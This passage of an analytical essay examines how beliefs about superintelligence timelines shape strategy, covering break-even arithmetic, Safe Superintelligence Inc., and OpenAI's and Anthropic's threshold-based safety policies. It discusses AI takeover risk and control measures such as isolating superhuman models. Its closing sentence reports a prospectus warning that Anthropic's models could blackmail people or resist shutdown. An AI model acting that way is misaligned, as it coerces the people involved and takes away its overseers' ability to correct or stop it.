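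Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from an AI Futures Project example, so they are not evidence about the real danger. The calibration also can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if the period lasts less than about 13 months, and Lifland thinks even the longer step to superintelligence could take under a year. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any of the totals, and it counts against the hope that a careful company can slow the race by example.

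### The break-even rule

Strategies also compete for the same people and money. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is p. One project has an effect E, but only if arrival is early, and another has an effect L, but only if it is late. The first has the higher expected value when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × L, or:

E / L > (1 − p) / p

| Chance of early arrival | Break-even E/L, if the alternative helps only when arrival is late | Break-even E/L, if the alternative helps equally either way |
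|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.67 |

If the chance of an early arrival (p) is 30%, work that is useful only for an early arrival has to achieve more than 2.33 times as much as work that is useful only for a later one. At 60%, it is worth choosing even if it achieves only 70% as much. The last column is for alternatives that help in both cases, such as Clark's "no regret" actions. Early-only work has to achieve more than 1/p times as much as these, which is about 1.67 times as much even at 60%.

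In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The break-even ratio is 1.86 at 35% and 0.54 at 65%. Two people whose estimates fall within that range could agree on how effective each project is and still choose different projects.

The rule also shows how much value a slow project loses. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of its value. That is a smaller loss than many people expect, and a book could easily be several times better than an author's next-best option. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would expect the book to keep only 40% of its value.

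### Whether to act as if early dates were certain

Some people argue that they should plan for an early arrival even if it is unlikely, because they would have the most influence in that case. If superintelligence comes soon, few others will have prepared, and the danger will be greater. In terms of the break-even rule, they are claiming that E is much larger than L.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests the claim by comparing full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The early date has advantages. Today's safety researchers have close ties to the leading companies, and if automation came later, governments and other funders would do more of the work without them. But later dates leave more time to train people and build organisations. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work,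 has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between two and six times as large.

Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if what follows is likely to be good. Two Forethought authors estimate that a future without a takeover is 29% or 54% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A project aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by that much more than one aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable.

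If 2027 and 2035 are the only possible dates, combining this with the break-even rule gives a threshold of 3.0 to 3.6 when the chance of 2027 is 30%, and 0.86 to 1.03 when it is 60%. These numbers are rough, and the authors admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured the early date.

Forethought concludes that people should plan for different dates depending on their role. Experienced researchers who can start now should probably focus on early dates. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, may have the most influence if AI arrives later still.

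Even a large difference in influence doesn't justify treating an early arrival as certain. If the chance of an early arrival is 30% and a person would have three times as much influence in that case, early arrival gets a weight of 0.9 and late arrival 0.7. Work aimed at an early arrival then deserves 56% of the total weight, which leaves 44% for work aimed at later dates. Some of that later work can wait, but a new research field or a safety community in China takes years to build.

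People can also confuse the weight with the forecast. Someone who plans for 2027 because it matters most may start telling others that 2027 is the likely date, and those people will then plan with the wrong value of p.

### Accumulated hardware

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that an early arrival of AGI could be safer, whereas most arguments for speed accept that it is more dangerous. If AGI arrives while chips are scarce, its owner can run only a limited number of copies, and further progress has to wait for more chips. After years of chip-building, a software breakthrough can spread at once across an enormous stock of hardware, which researchers call a compute overhang. Altman therefore expected shorter timelines to bring a slower takeoff, which would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

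The argument depends on the stock of hardware growing at about the same rate whether or not companies race. This premise now looks weak. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely objected that Altman's own plans to expand chip production would create the hardware he had warned about. Since then, AI companies have raced to buy chips and build data centres, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand. Nobody can measure how many chips would exist without the race, but there would surely be fewer.

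Forecasters also mostly expect the opposite link between dates and speed. Forethought thinks takeoff would probably be slower if it came later, partly because harder problems would cause both the delay and the slow takeoff. That is a good reason to expect later takeoffs to be slower, but it is little reason to expect a deliberate delay to slow takeoff, because delaying would increase the supply of chips without making the problems harder.

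A weaker version of Altman's argument therefore holds, as a warning about how to slow down. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. If they halve the share they spend on capability research, the 18-month period grows by only 23%, to 22.1 months, because they reach each later stage with more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the same cut would lengthen it by 41%. To stretch the period to 69 months, Gan's formula implies that companies would have to cut the research share of their computing power from 50% to less than 0.1%. The chance of catastrophe still falls steeply in the model, since safety research continues in the meantime. But a slowdown that doesn't limit chip-building has to nearly halt capability research to gain that much time, and ending it suddenly would release all the computing power that had accumulated.

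### Betting everything on one date

After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz criticised all-in plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as those with no fallback if nothing decisive happens in 2027. Clark worried about the second mistake in dramatic public warnings. If the predicted harm doesn't come, the people who issued the warning look like Chicken Little, and the public may ignore the next one. Ord expects *AI 2027* to do some damage of this kind because so many people took it as a firm prediction.

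Splitting resources usually protects against both mistakes while giving up only a modest amount of benefit. Suppose early and late work are equally effective and each has diminishing returns, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. With a 60% chance of early arrival, spending everything on early work has an expected value of 0.6 and achieves nothing if arrival is late. The best split puts 69% into early work, which raises the expected value to 0.72 and still achieves more than half of the possible benefit if arrival is late.

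The calculation changes for projects that are useless at half size. A company that secures only half of its computers against spies may gain almost nothing. One person also can't easily be both a specialist in emergency planning and the founder of a new academic field. Individuals and small organisations may therefore do better to concentrate on one date, as long as others prepare for the other dates.

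An all-in plan can fail even if superintelligence arrives when expected. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticise the common view that everything depends on aligning the first superintelligence, which would then solve all other problems. New weapons could appear, or whoever controls the AI could seize power, before the superintelligence can help.

Expecting superintelligence too early is easier to recover from than expecting it too late. People who prepared for 2027 and reach 2030 without superintelligence can make a new plan if they still have money and credibility, whereas those who prepared only for 2040 may get no second chance if it arrives in 2027. This favours leaning towards early dates, but only with plans that leave enough money and credibility to start again.

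## Safe Superintelligence and other companies with a single goal

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) exists because its founders thought superintelligence was close enough to build directly. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. In November 2023, Sutskever had voted with OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, then changed sides within days. He left OpenAI in May 2024. According to Business Day (2024), OpenAI then dismantled his team, which had been preparing to keep AI aligned with human values once it exceeded human intelligence.

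### The founding statement as an argument

The founders explained Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in just over 200 words on its website. They began by claiming that superintelligence is "within reach", and the rest of their plan depends on that claim. They gave no year, definition or probability, so nobody can check whether the claim is accurate. Gross came closer to giving a date in September 2024, when he told Reuters that SSI would spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market. That period ended around September 2026.

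The founders call safe superintelligence the most important *technical* problem of our time, which assumes that engineers can solve most of it. According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, Sutskever said he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for content moderation. Inspectors can shut down a nuclear plant, but the founders' statement includes no equivalent oversight.

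The founders of Safe Superintelligence claim that superintelligence is near and conclude that the company should have "one goal and one product", with no product cycles to distract the staff. This assumes that weaker products would take more time and attention than the lessons from them would justify. It also assumes that a small team can keep up with companies that use their sales revenue to pay for computing power.

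SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. To do this, it needs a way to measure how far ahead safety is and someone willing to hold back research when the lead disappears, but the founders named neither.

SSI's founders wrote that their investors and business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted that it was unclear how those investors would earn a return. SSI has an ordinary for-profit structure, whereas OpenAI had a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss its chief executive. As far as outsiders can tell, SSI is therefore protected from commercial pressure only by its choice of patient investors, who could change their minds.

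### Funding and the loss of a founder

SSI raised its first $1 billion by September 2024, when it had ten employees. The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. People close to the deal put the company's value at $5 billion.

By April 2025 investors valued SSI at $32 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Alphabet and Nvidia had invested, and Alphabet's cloud business was selling SSI access to Google's own AI chips, which SSI used for most of its research. Alphabet also competed with SSI through Google DeepMind.

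Whether $32 billion was a sensible price for SSI depends heavily on when it succeeds. The table shows what the company would have to be worth at that point to give an investor a return of 20% a year, assuming it earns nothing and issues no more shares until then.

| Years until success | If success is certain | If success has a one in ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| 20 | $1.2 trillion | $12 trillion |

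An investor who gives SSI a one in ten chance of success, and expects success to take five years, needs it to become a very large company to justify this price. If the investor expects to wait 20 years, SSI would have to become bigger than any company in history. Investors can be patient at this price only if they expect early success, a high chance of success or a buyer for their shares along the way.

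Meta offered to acquire SSI in 2025, while the company was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and Sutskever refused. His co-founder Gross left for Meta's new superintelligence group that July, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave a company making many breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross had gained a lot of money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

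Gross's departure is weak evidence about SSI's research, because he was responsible for computing power and fundraising. It is stronger evidence against the claim that everyone involved was "aligned to achieve SSI". Choosing investors who were willing to wait did not prevent one of the founders from leaving for a better offer.

### Sutskever's forecast and his view of current methods

Sutskever told Patel that he expected it would take "5 to 20" years to build a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Counting from the interview, that means 2030 to 2045. He didn't give a median or say how likely the date was to fall outside that range.

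The milestone also differs from superintelligence as most forecasters define it. Sutskever compares the first such system to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who could become a programmer or a doctor. It would start work before it could do every job, and would learn the skills through practice. Copies could learn many jobs at once and, as Patel suggested, pool what they had learned, which people can't do. A forecaster who waits for AI that already outperforms the best humans at nearly everything would date superintelligence later, even if events unfolded the same way.

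Sutskever doesn't expect current methods to produce superintelligence, unlike many people who predict it will arrive early. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies mainly added data and computing power to a known recipe. The supply of data for that recipe is finite. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out".

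His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are an extreme version of the first. This would explain how a model can excel on hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He also suspects that researchers design training tasks with the public tests in mind, so test scores rise faster than general ability.

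Evolution might explain part of the human advantage in learning. LeCun's teenage driver learns quickly, but with eyes and reflexes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever therefore puts more weight on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn them reliably from little data, so he concludes that humans have a better general way of learning, which machines could in principle match. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for language and navigation. Sutskever also allowed that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

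He was vague about the solution. He discussed value functions, which estimate during a task how well it is going. A model that takes thousands of steps to solve a problem would otherwise learn nothing until someone grades the final answer, but a value function could let it learn much earlier that it had taken a wrong turn. He thinks value functions only make training more efficient, though, and don't fix generalisation. He said he had many opinions about what would fix it, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

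A year later, his forecast of a stall looks doubtful, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. His complaint about learning has held up better, and Patel still shared it in November 2026.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has its best chance if superintelligence is fairly close and the usual methods don't lead to it. If the usual methods are enough, larger companies will probably build it first. If those companies' AI systems can find the missing method themselves, as Patel now expects, SSI's ideas may give it only a short lead. An early date alone is therefore a weak argument for SSI, and its backers also have to believe that Sutskever knows something other researchers don't.

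### How much computing power new ideas need

By November 2025 SSI had raised $3 billion. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, SSI's total funding would have paid for six or seven months of OpenAI's experiments.

Sutskever replied that larger companies spend much of their money on running models for customers and on engineers and salespeople, and divide their research among many projects, so the gap in computing power for any one idea is smaller than the totals suggest. He also argued that important ideas have needed little computing power to demonstrate. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped build in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 used no more than 64 for any experiment.

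Patel objected that people recognised the transformer's importance only after others had tested it at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 promising ideas and limited computing power might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer. The examples are also all successes, and leave out ideas that worked on two processors but failed on two thousand. Still, a company that pursues a few ideas needs fewer large tests than one that has to keep improving a range of products.

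### Second thoughts about waiting

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He gave two reasons the plan might change, one of which was that timelines might "turn out to be long". By its chief executive's account, then, SSI's strategy depends on when superintelligence arrives. But his range of five to 20 years is too wide to determine the strategy, because SSI could perhaps go five years without a product but probably not 20.

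His other reason was that it is valuable for people to see powerful AI in use. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do can't compare with watching an AI do it. Over the previous year, he had come to believe that even most people who work on AI can't imagine much stronger systems, and that showing such systems would push companies to be more careful and governments to act. He now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and said this might affect SSI's plans.

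That is a large change from the company's original plan to make superintelligence its first product. Sutskever still saw a good case for that plan, because a company that sells products has to join what he called the rat race and make difficult trade-offs, while one that stays out can focus on research until it is ready. He also said that even a company that goes straight for superintelligence would release its system gradually, so the choice was about how capable the first release should be.

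He described the company more modestly than the founding statement did. He said SSI had some promising ideas about generalisation and wanted to find out whether they were right, and he called the company "an attempt to be a voice and a participant". When asked how it would make money, he said the answer would reveal itself.

### Nvidia's investment and the August rumours

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced a new investment in SSI. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth $5 billion. SSI had by then raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

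SSI wrote that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, and that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, noted that the company still had no product or revenue. The plan fits Sutskever's statement the year before that a company can test an idea with little computing power but needs far more to build the best system with it.

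Tenfold growth would narrow the gap with larger companies without closing it. If SSI started with a fiftieth of a rival's computing power and grew tenfold in a year while the rival grew fourfold, SSI would finish with a twentieth. Even a method several times as efficient as the rival's would make up only part of the difference.

Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI after getting "rare access" to research that SSI keeps secret (NVIDIA, 2026). This is the best outside evidence that SSI has found something promising, because Nvidia employs people who can judge such work and the investment is large. But SSI will spend much of its money on Nvidia's chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that Nvidia will probably recover the investment this way. The deal also helps Nvidia win over a customer that had mostly used Google's chips, so it could make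 sense even if Nvidia thought SSI was unlikely to succeed.

In August several people hinted that SSI was about to release its first model. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the rumours:

- Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release a model that month.
- Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, wrote on 25 August that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year. He did not name the model or the company.
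- The commentator Andrew Curran passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

Globes also cited a researcher at the University of Toronto, who described a model with a remarkable memory but didn't name the company behind it. Its other sources, unnamed experts, thought SSI's model could update its own weights as it read. Of all these people, only Baker explicitly gave a launch date for SSI. The claims about continual learning fit Sutskever's interests, but anyone who had heard his interview could have guessed them.

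SSI appears to have released no model by early December 2026. In July, SiliconANGLE found no notable models or research papers from the company, and Baker's August date passed without a public launch. SSI may have had a model and delayed it, let a few people test one in private, or never planned an August release. Releasing any model short of a superintelligence would have departed from the company's original plan.

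### Whether a single goal makes superintelligence safer

Having nothing to sell makes it easier for SSI to prioritise safety. A company with customers loses money when it delays a model, and its researchers spend time on features unrelated to safety. SSI has no customers to disappoint if it discards a promising system. It also publishes nothing, so it avoids teaching less careful developers how to build stronger AI.

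However, Globes reports estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Competitors release stronger models every few months, which makes waiting look riskier to those investors. SSI has no revenue and will need outside funding for its next set of chips, so it is less free to disappoint investors than a company with revenue would be.

Without users, SSI also loses one of the main ways engineers make things safer. Patel's examples were aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Gradual release would give SSI some of this feedback, but SSI would begin with a much more powerful system than ChatGPT was, so early failures could do more harm. Sutskever also describes an AI that keeps learning after release, so the tests SSI runs beforehand can't cover what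 it will later become.

Sutskever has a technical reason for working on safety and capabilities together. He suspects that AI is hard to align partly because models learn human values in a fragile way, and that this is another case of poor generalisation. A model that generalised like a person might more reliably learn both a new job and what people care about. If he is right, SSI won't have to choose between safety and capabilities as often as other companies do. But a model that understands human values may still not act on them, and Sutskever described the effect of better generalisation on alignment as an open question. A discovery that improved safety in this way would also make AI much more powerful.

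Sutskever proposes building AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel replied that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this goal might not keep humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best goal. He also wanted to limit the power of the strongest systems, but didn't know how.

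Nobody outside SSI can check whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities. METR's assessment of Anthropic had large redactions, but outsiders at least saw the data and published a conclusion. Nvidia is the only outside organisation publicly known to have examined SSI's research closely, and it did so as an investor and supplier. SSI could invite an independent evaluator without revealing its methods to competitors, at little cost compared with its spending on chips. Until it does, outsiders have to trust its founders' claim that safety "always remains ahead".

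SSI also adds a competitor, and in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding teams usually makes each one less careful. The effect is smaller if SSI's staff would otherwise have done the same work at OpenAI, and the company had only about 50 employees in mid-2025. Its effect could become much larger if it succeeds. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a system that learns like a human, others will see that a different approach is possible and try to find it, even though they won't know how the system works.

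Sutskever also expects several companies to build superintelligence at roughly the same time. In that case, SSI can't make the world safe just by building a safe system first, because the other companies' systems have to be safe too. He hopes that companies will converge on similar safety strategies as AI becomes visibly powerful, and he predicted that fierce competitors would begin to work together. But other companies can't adopt a method that SSI keeps secret to protect its lead, so SSI would at some point have to share at least its safety work. It has not explained when or how it would do this.

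### Other start-ups

Reflection AI has a similar goal to SSI but has released a product. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in 2024 to build superintelligent autonomous systems, starting with software engineering. It introduced a coding agent in 2025 and later that year raised $2 billion to develop models whose weights anyone could download, with the first planned for 2026. Reflection therefore gets feedback from users, which SSI gives up, but it has to compete with other companies that sell coding tools.

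Ineffable Intelligence is closer to SSI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded it to build superintelligence that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text. The company is also betting that scaling up language models is not enough. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that six people from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and a Seattle venture capital firm had joined with the title of co-founder, although none had founded the company.

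Neither company appears to have published a target year for superintelligence. A start-up has little reason to name one, since it risks embarrassment if the date is early and may discourage investors if it is late. Sutskever's range gives some indication, but it spans 15 years, and a company that could reasonably plan to sell nothing until 2030 might not be able to do so until 2045.

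## Timeline beliefs in the plans of the largest AI developers

The largest AI developers have published more dates than the start-ups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have plans that depend on when powerful AI arrives or how fast it is improving. Some of these plans name a calendar date, and others take effect when a measurement reaches a threshold. By November 2026, several of these dates and thresholds had been reached or were close.

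### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

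This trigger is a forecast that OpenAI makes itself, and OpenAI also decides which rivals deserve its help. The clause also works well only if one project is far ahead. Suppose three companies are equally close to AGI, and there is a 90% chance that exactly one of them builds it within two years. Each has a 30% chance, so none passes 50%, even though AGI will probably arrive within two years.

The race in late 2026 looks more like this example than like the one OpenAI imagined. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply that AGI, as the Charter defines it, is more likely than not within two years. OpenAI could still reply that no single rival has a better than 50% chance of building it in that time, or that it expects to build it first.

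### OpenAI's dates for alignment and automated research

In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It gave a new "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning it, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a very large scale.

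The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team never received the promised 20%. OpenAI did not cite a later expected date for superintelligence as a reason for ending the team. The team's deadline, July 2027, now falls in the year when Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

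In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet these goals but that the public should know about them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the 2028 system as one that could carry out larger research projects on its own.

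Altman announced no test for the first goal, so whether OpenAI has met it depends on what one expects of an intern. By a loose standard, it probably has. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the delegated research tasks that take people a few hours, and one of its models did much of the work of training a smaller one. A supervised intern who did this would be useful. But people usually expect interns to learn on the job, which current models do poorly, and AI agents have failed when outsiders gave them whole research projects.

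The second goal, set for March 2028, sounded ambitious in 2025 but is now later than some outside forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is at least as demanding a milestone, in 2027 if nobody slows down. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its abandoned target date for alignment.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also depends on measurements. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One way to reach "Critical" is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI wrote that it would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

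A company could therefore use many automated interns without reaching "High", and progress could become four times as fast without meeting the speed test for "Critical". OpenAI placed its July 2026 models below both thresholds.

### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story as the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing superintelligence developers. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a Chinese account of the report, gives the details:

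- An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce safety standards. Altman prefers this option, which he, Sutskever and Greg Brockman had already suggested in May 2023.
- The main AI companies would merge or pool their results in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply new models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, who proposed something similar about ten years ago.
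- The first company whose AI can improve itself would use its wealth to take computing power away from everyone else and "melt" their processors. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky himself campaigns for an international halt.

Altman said the last option was obviously bad and that he included it only for completeness. Some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has links to senior people there. Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), a podcast interview from later that month, also describes keeping superhuman models isolated during tests as an unsolved problem.

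Altman told staff that OpenAI had to decide within the next year which path to promote. That puts the deadline around October 2027, five months before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. Deciding then would leave little time to set up an international agency, and could be too late if the forecasts for 2027 are right.

According to 龙, Altman also said that both options he did not reject need large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not give way in the race for now. The Charter promised that OpenAI would give way to a suitable rival if AGI was close. Altman may think that no rival qualifies, but the reason he gave was competition, the pressure the clause was meant to counter.

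### Anthropic's reason for building powerful AI

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that AI might transform society within about a decade, that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe, and that much of the necessary safety research could only be done on the largest models. It stated its conclusion more directly in the constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), which says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

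An early date strengthens this argument. If superintelligence were 40 years away, a safety laboratory could stay a few years behind and study models that other companies had already released. If it is two years away, research on old models may come too late to help.

The argument also depends on Anthropic influencing its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks researchers who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic says it held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research. Four years later, METR found that Anthropic's own progress had roughly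 doubled in speed, so the effect on the field that Amodei concedes has probably grown.

Anthropic has also cited its timeline when asking others to act. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel laureates in most fields. It asked for stronger export controls, better security and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027, but the forecast did not commit Anthropic itself to any action.

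### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated research. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research.
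- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a given period, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two periods' growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold.

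The July version excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If ideas were running out so quickly that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI restored that rate, AI would have doubled progress compared with a world without it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the pace might stay steady. The company wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, which it admits has proved difficult to define.

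Crossing the threshold mainly adds a procedural duty and doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. If the company publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report about such models, it must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version and let them publish their views. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which every developer should be able to argue convincingly that the best-funded governments can't steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone.

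Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could show that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can contain the risk. Anthropic would then wait until it matched their precautions.

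These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and none knows how careful the others are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their strongest models private, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it is alone. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't say what would persuade it.

Earlier, stricter versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The company dropped this commitment in a February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic was now arguing for the option of an industry-wide pause, a few months after scrapping a pledge that promised something similar. The two positions are consistent if a pause by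 one company does no good, but a company that wants to keep developing its models also has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

### What Anthropic did as the threshold approached

Official descriptions of the pace changed quickly in 2026.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | AI is "well short" of doubling overall progress |
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
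| Late September | Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by Mowshowitz | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Progress has roughly doubled |

Before the summer, METR had objected in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report that the company's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

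The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, had been able to request an outside review since April, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, using a private version it had received for its wider assessment. On 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

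Anthropic had narrowed the definition a week before 15 July. The timing looks suspicious, but the new exclusion applies only when overall progress is steady or slowing. If progress had really doubled, as METR later estimated, the July change would have made no difference. The February rewrite matters more because it reduced what Anthropic had to do once it crossed the threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, judging by METR's report and the wording of the policy. METR's best estimate from the capabilities index was just under a doubling, with a wide interval. The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be, and it leaves the decision to the company. If a company waited until the whole interval was above 2, the true pace could have doubled months earlier. Since the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, Cotra's reading seems more natural.

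A formal announcement would change little at first. Anthropic had already let METR see the private report and publish a review, which is the main thing it must do once it crosses the threshold. The threshold has been more useful as a warning to outsiders, since it gave METR a definite claim to check and made Anthropic tell investors how close it was to crossing.

Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies have a legal reason to write it carefully. But companies also protect themselves by listing many risks that never materialise, so "may imminently meet" is weaker evidence than METR's measurement. The filing also warned that Anthropic's models could blackmail people or resist being shut down, according to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

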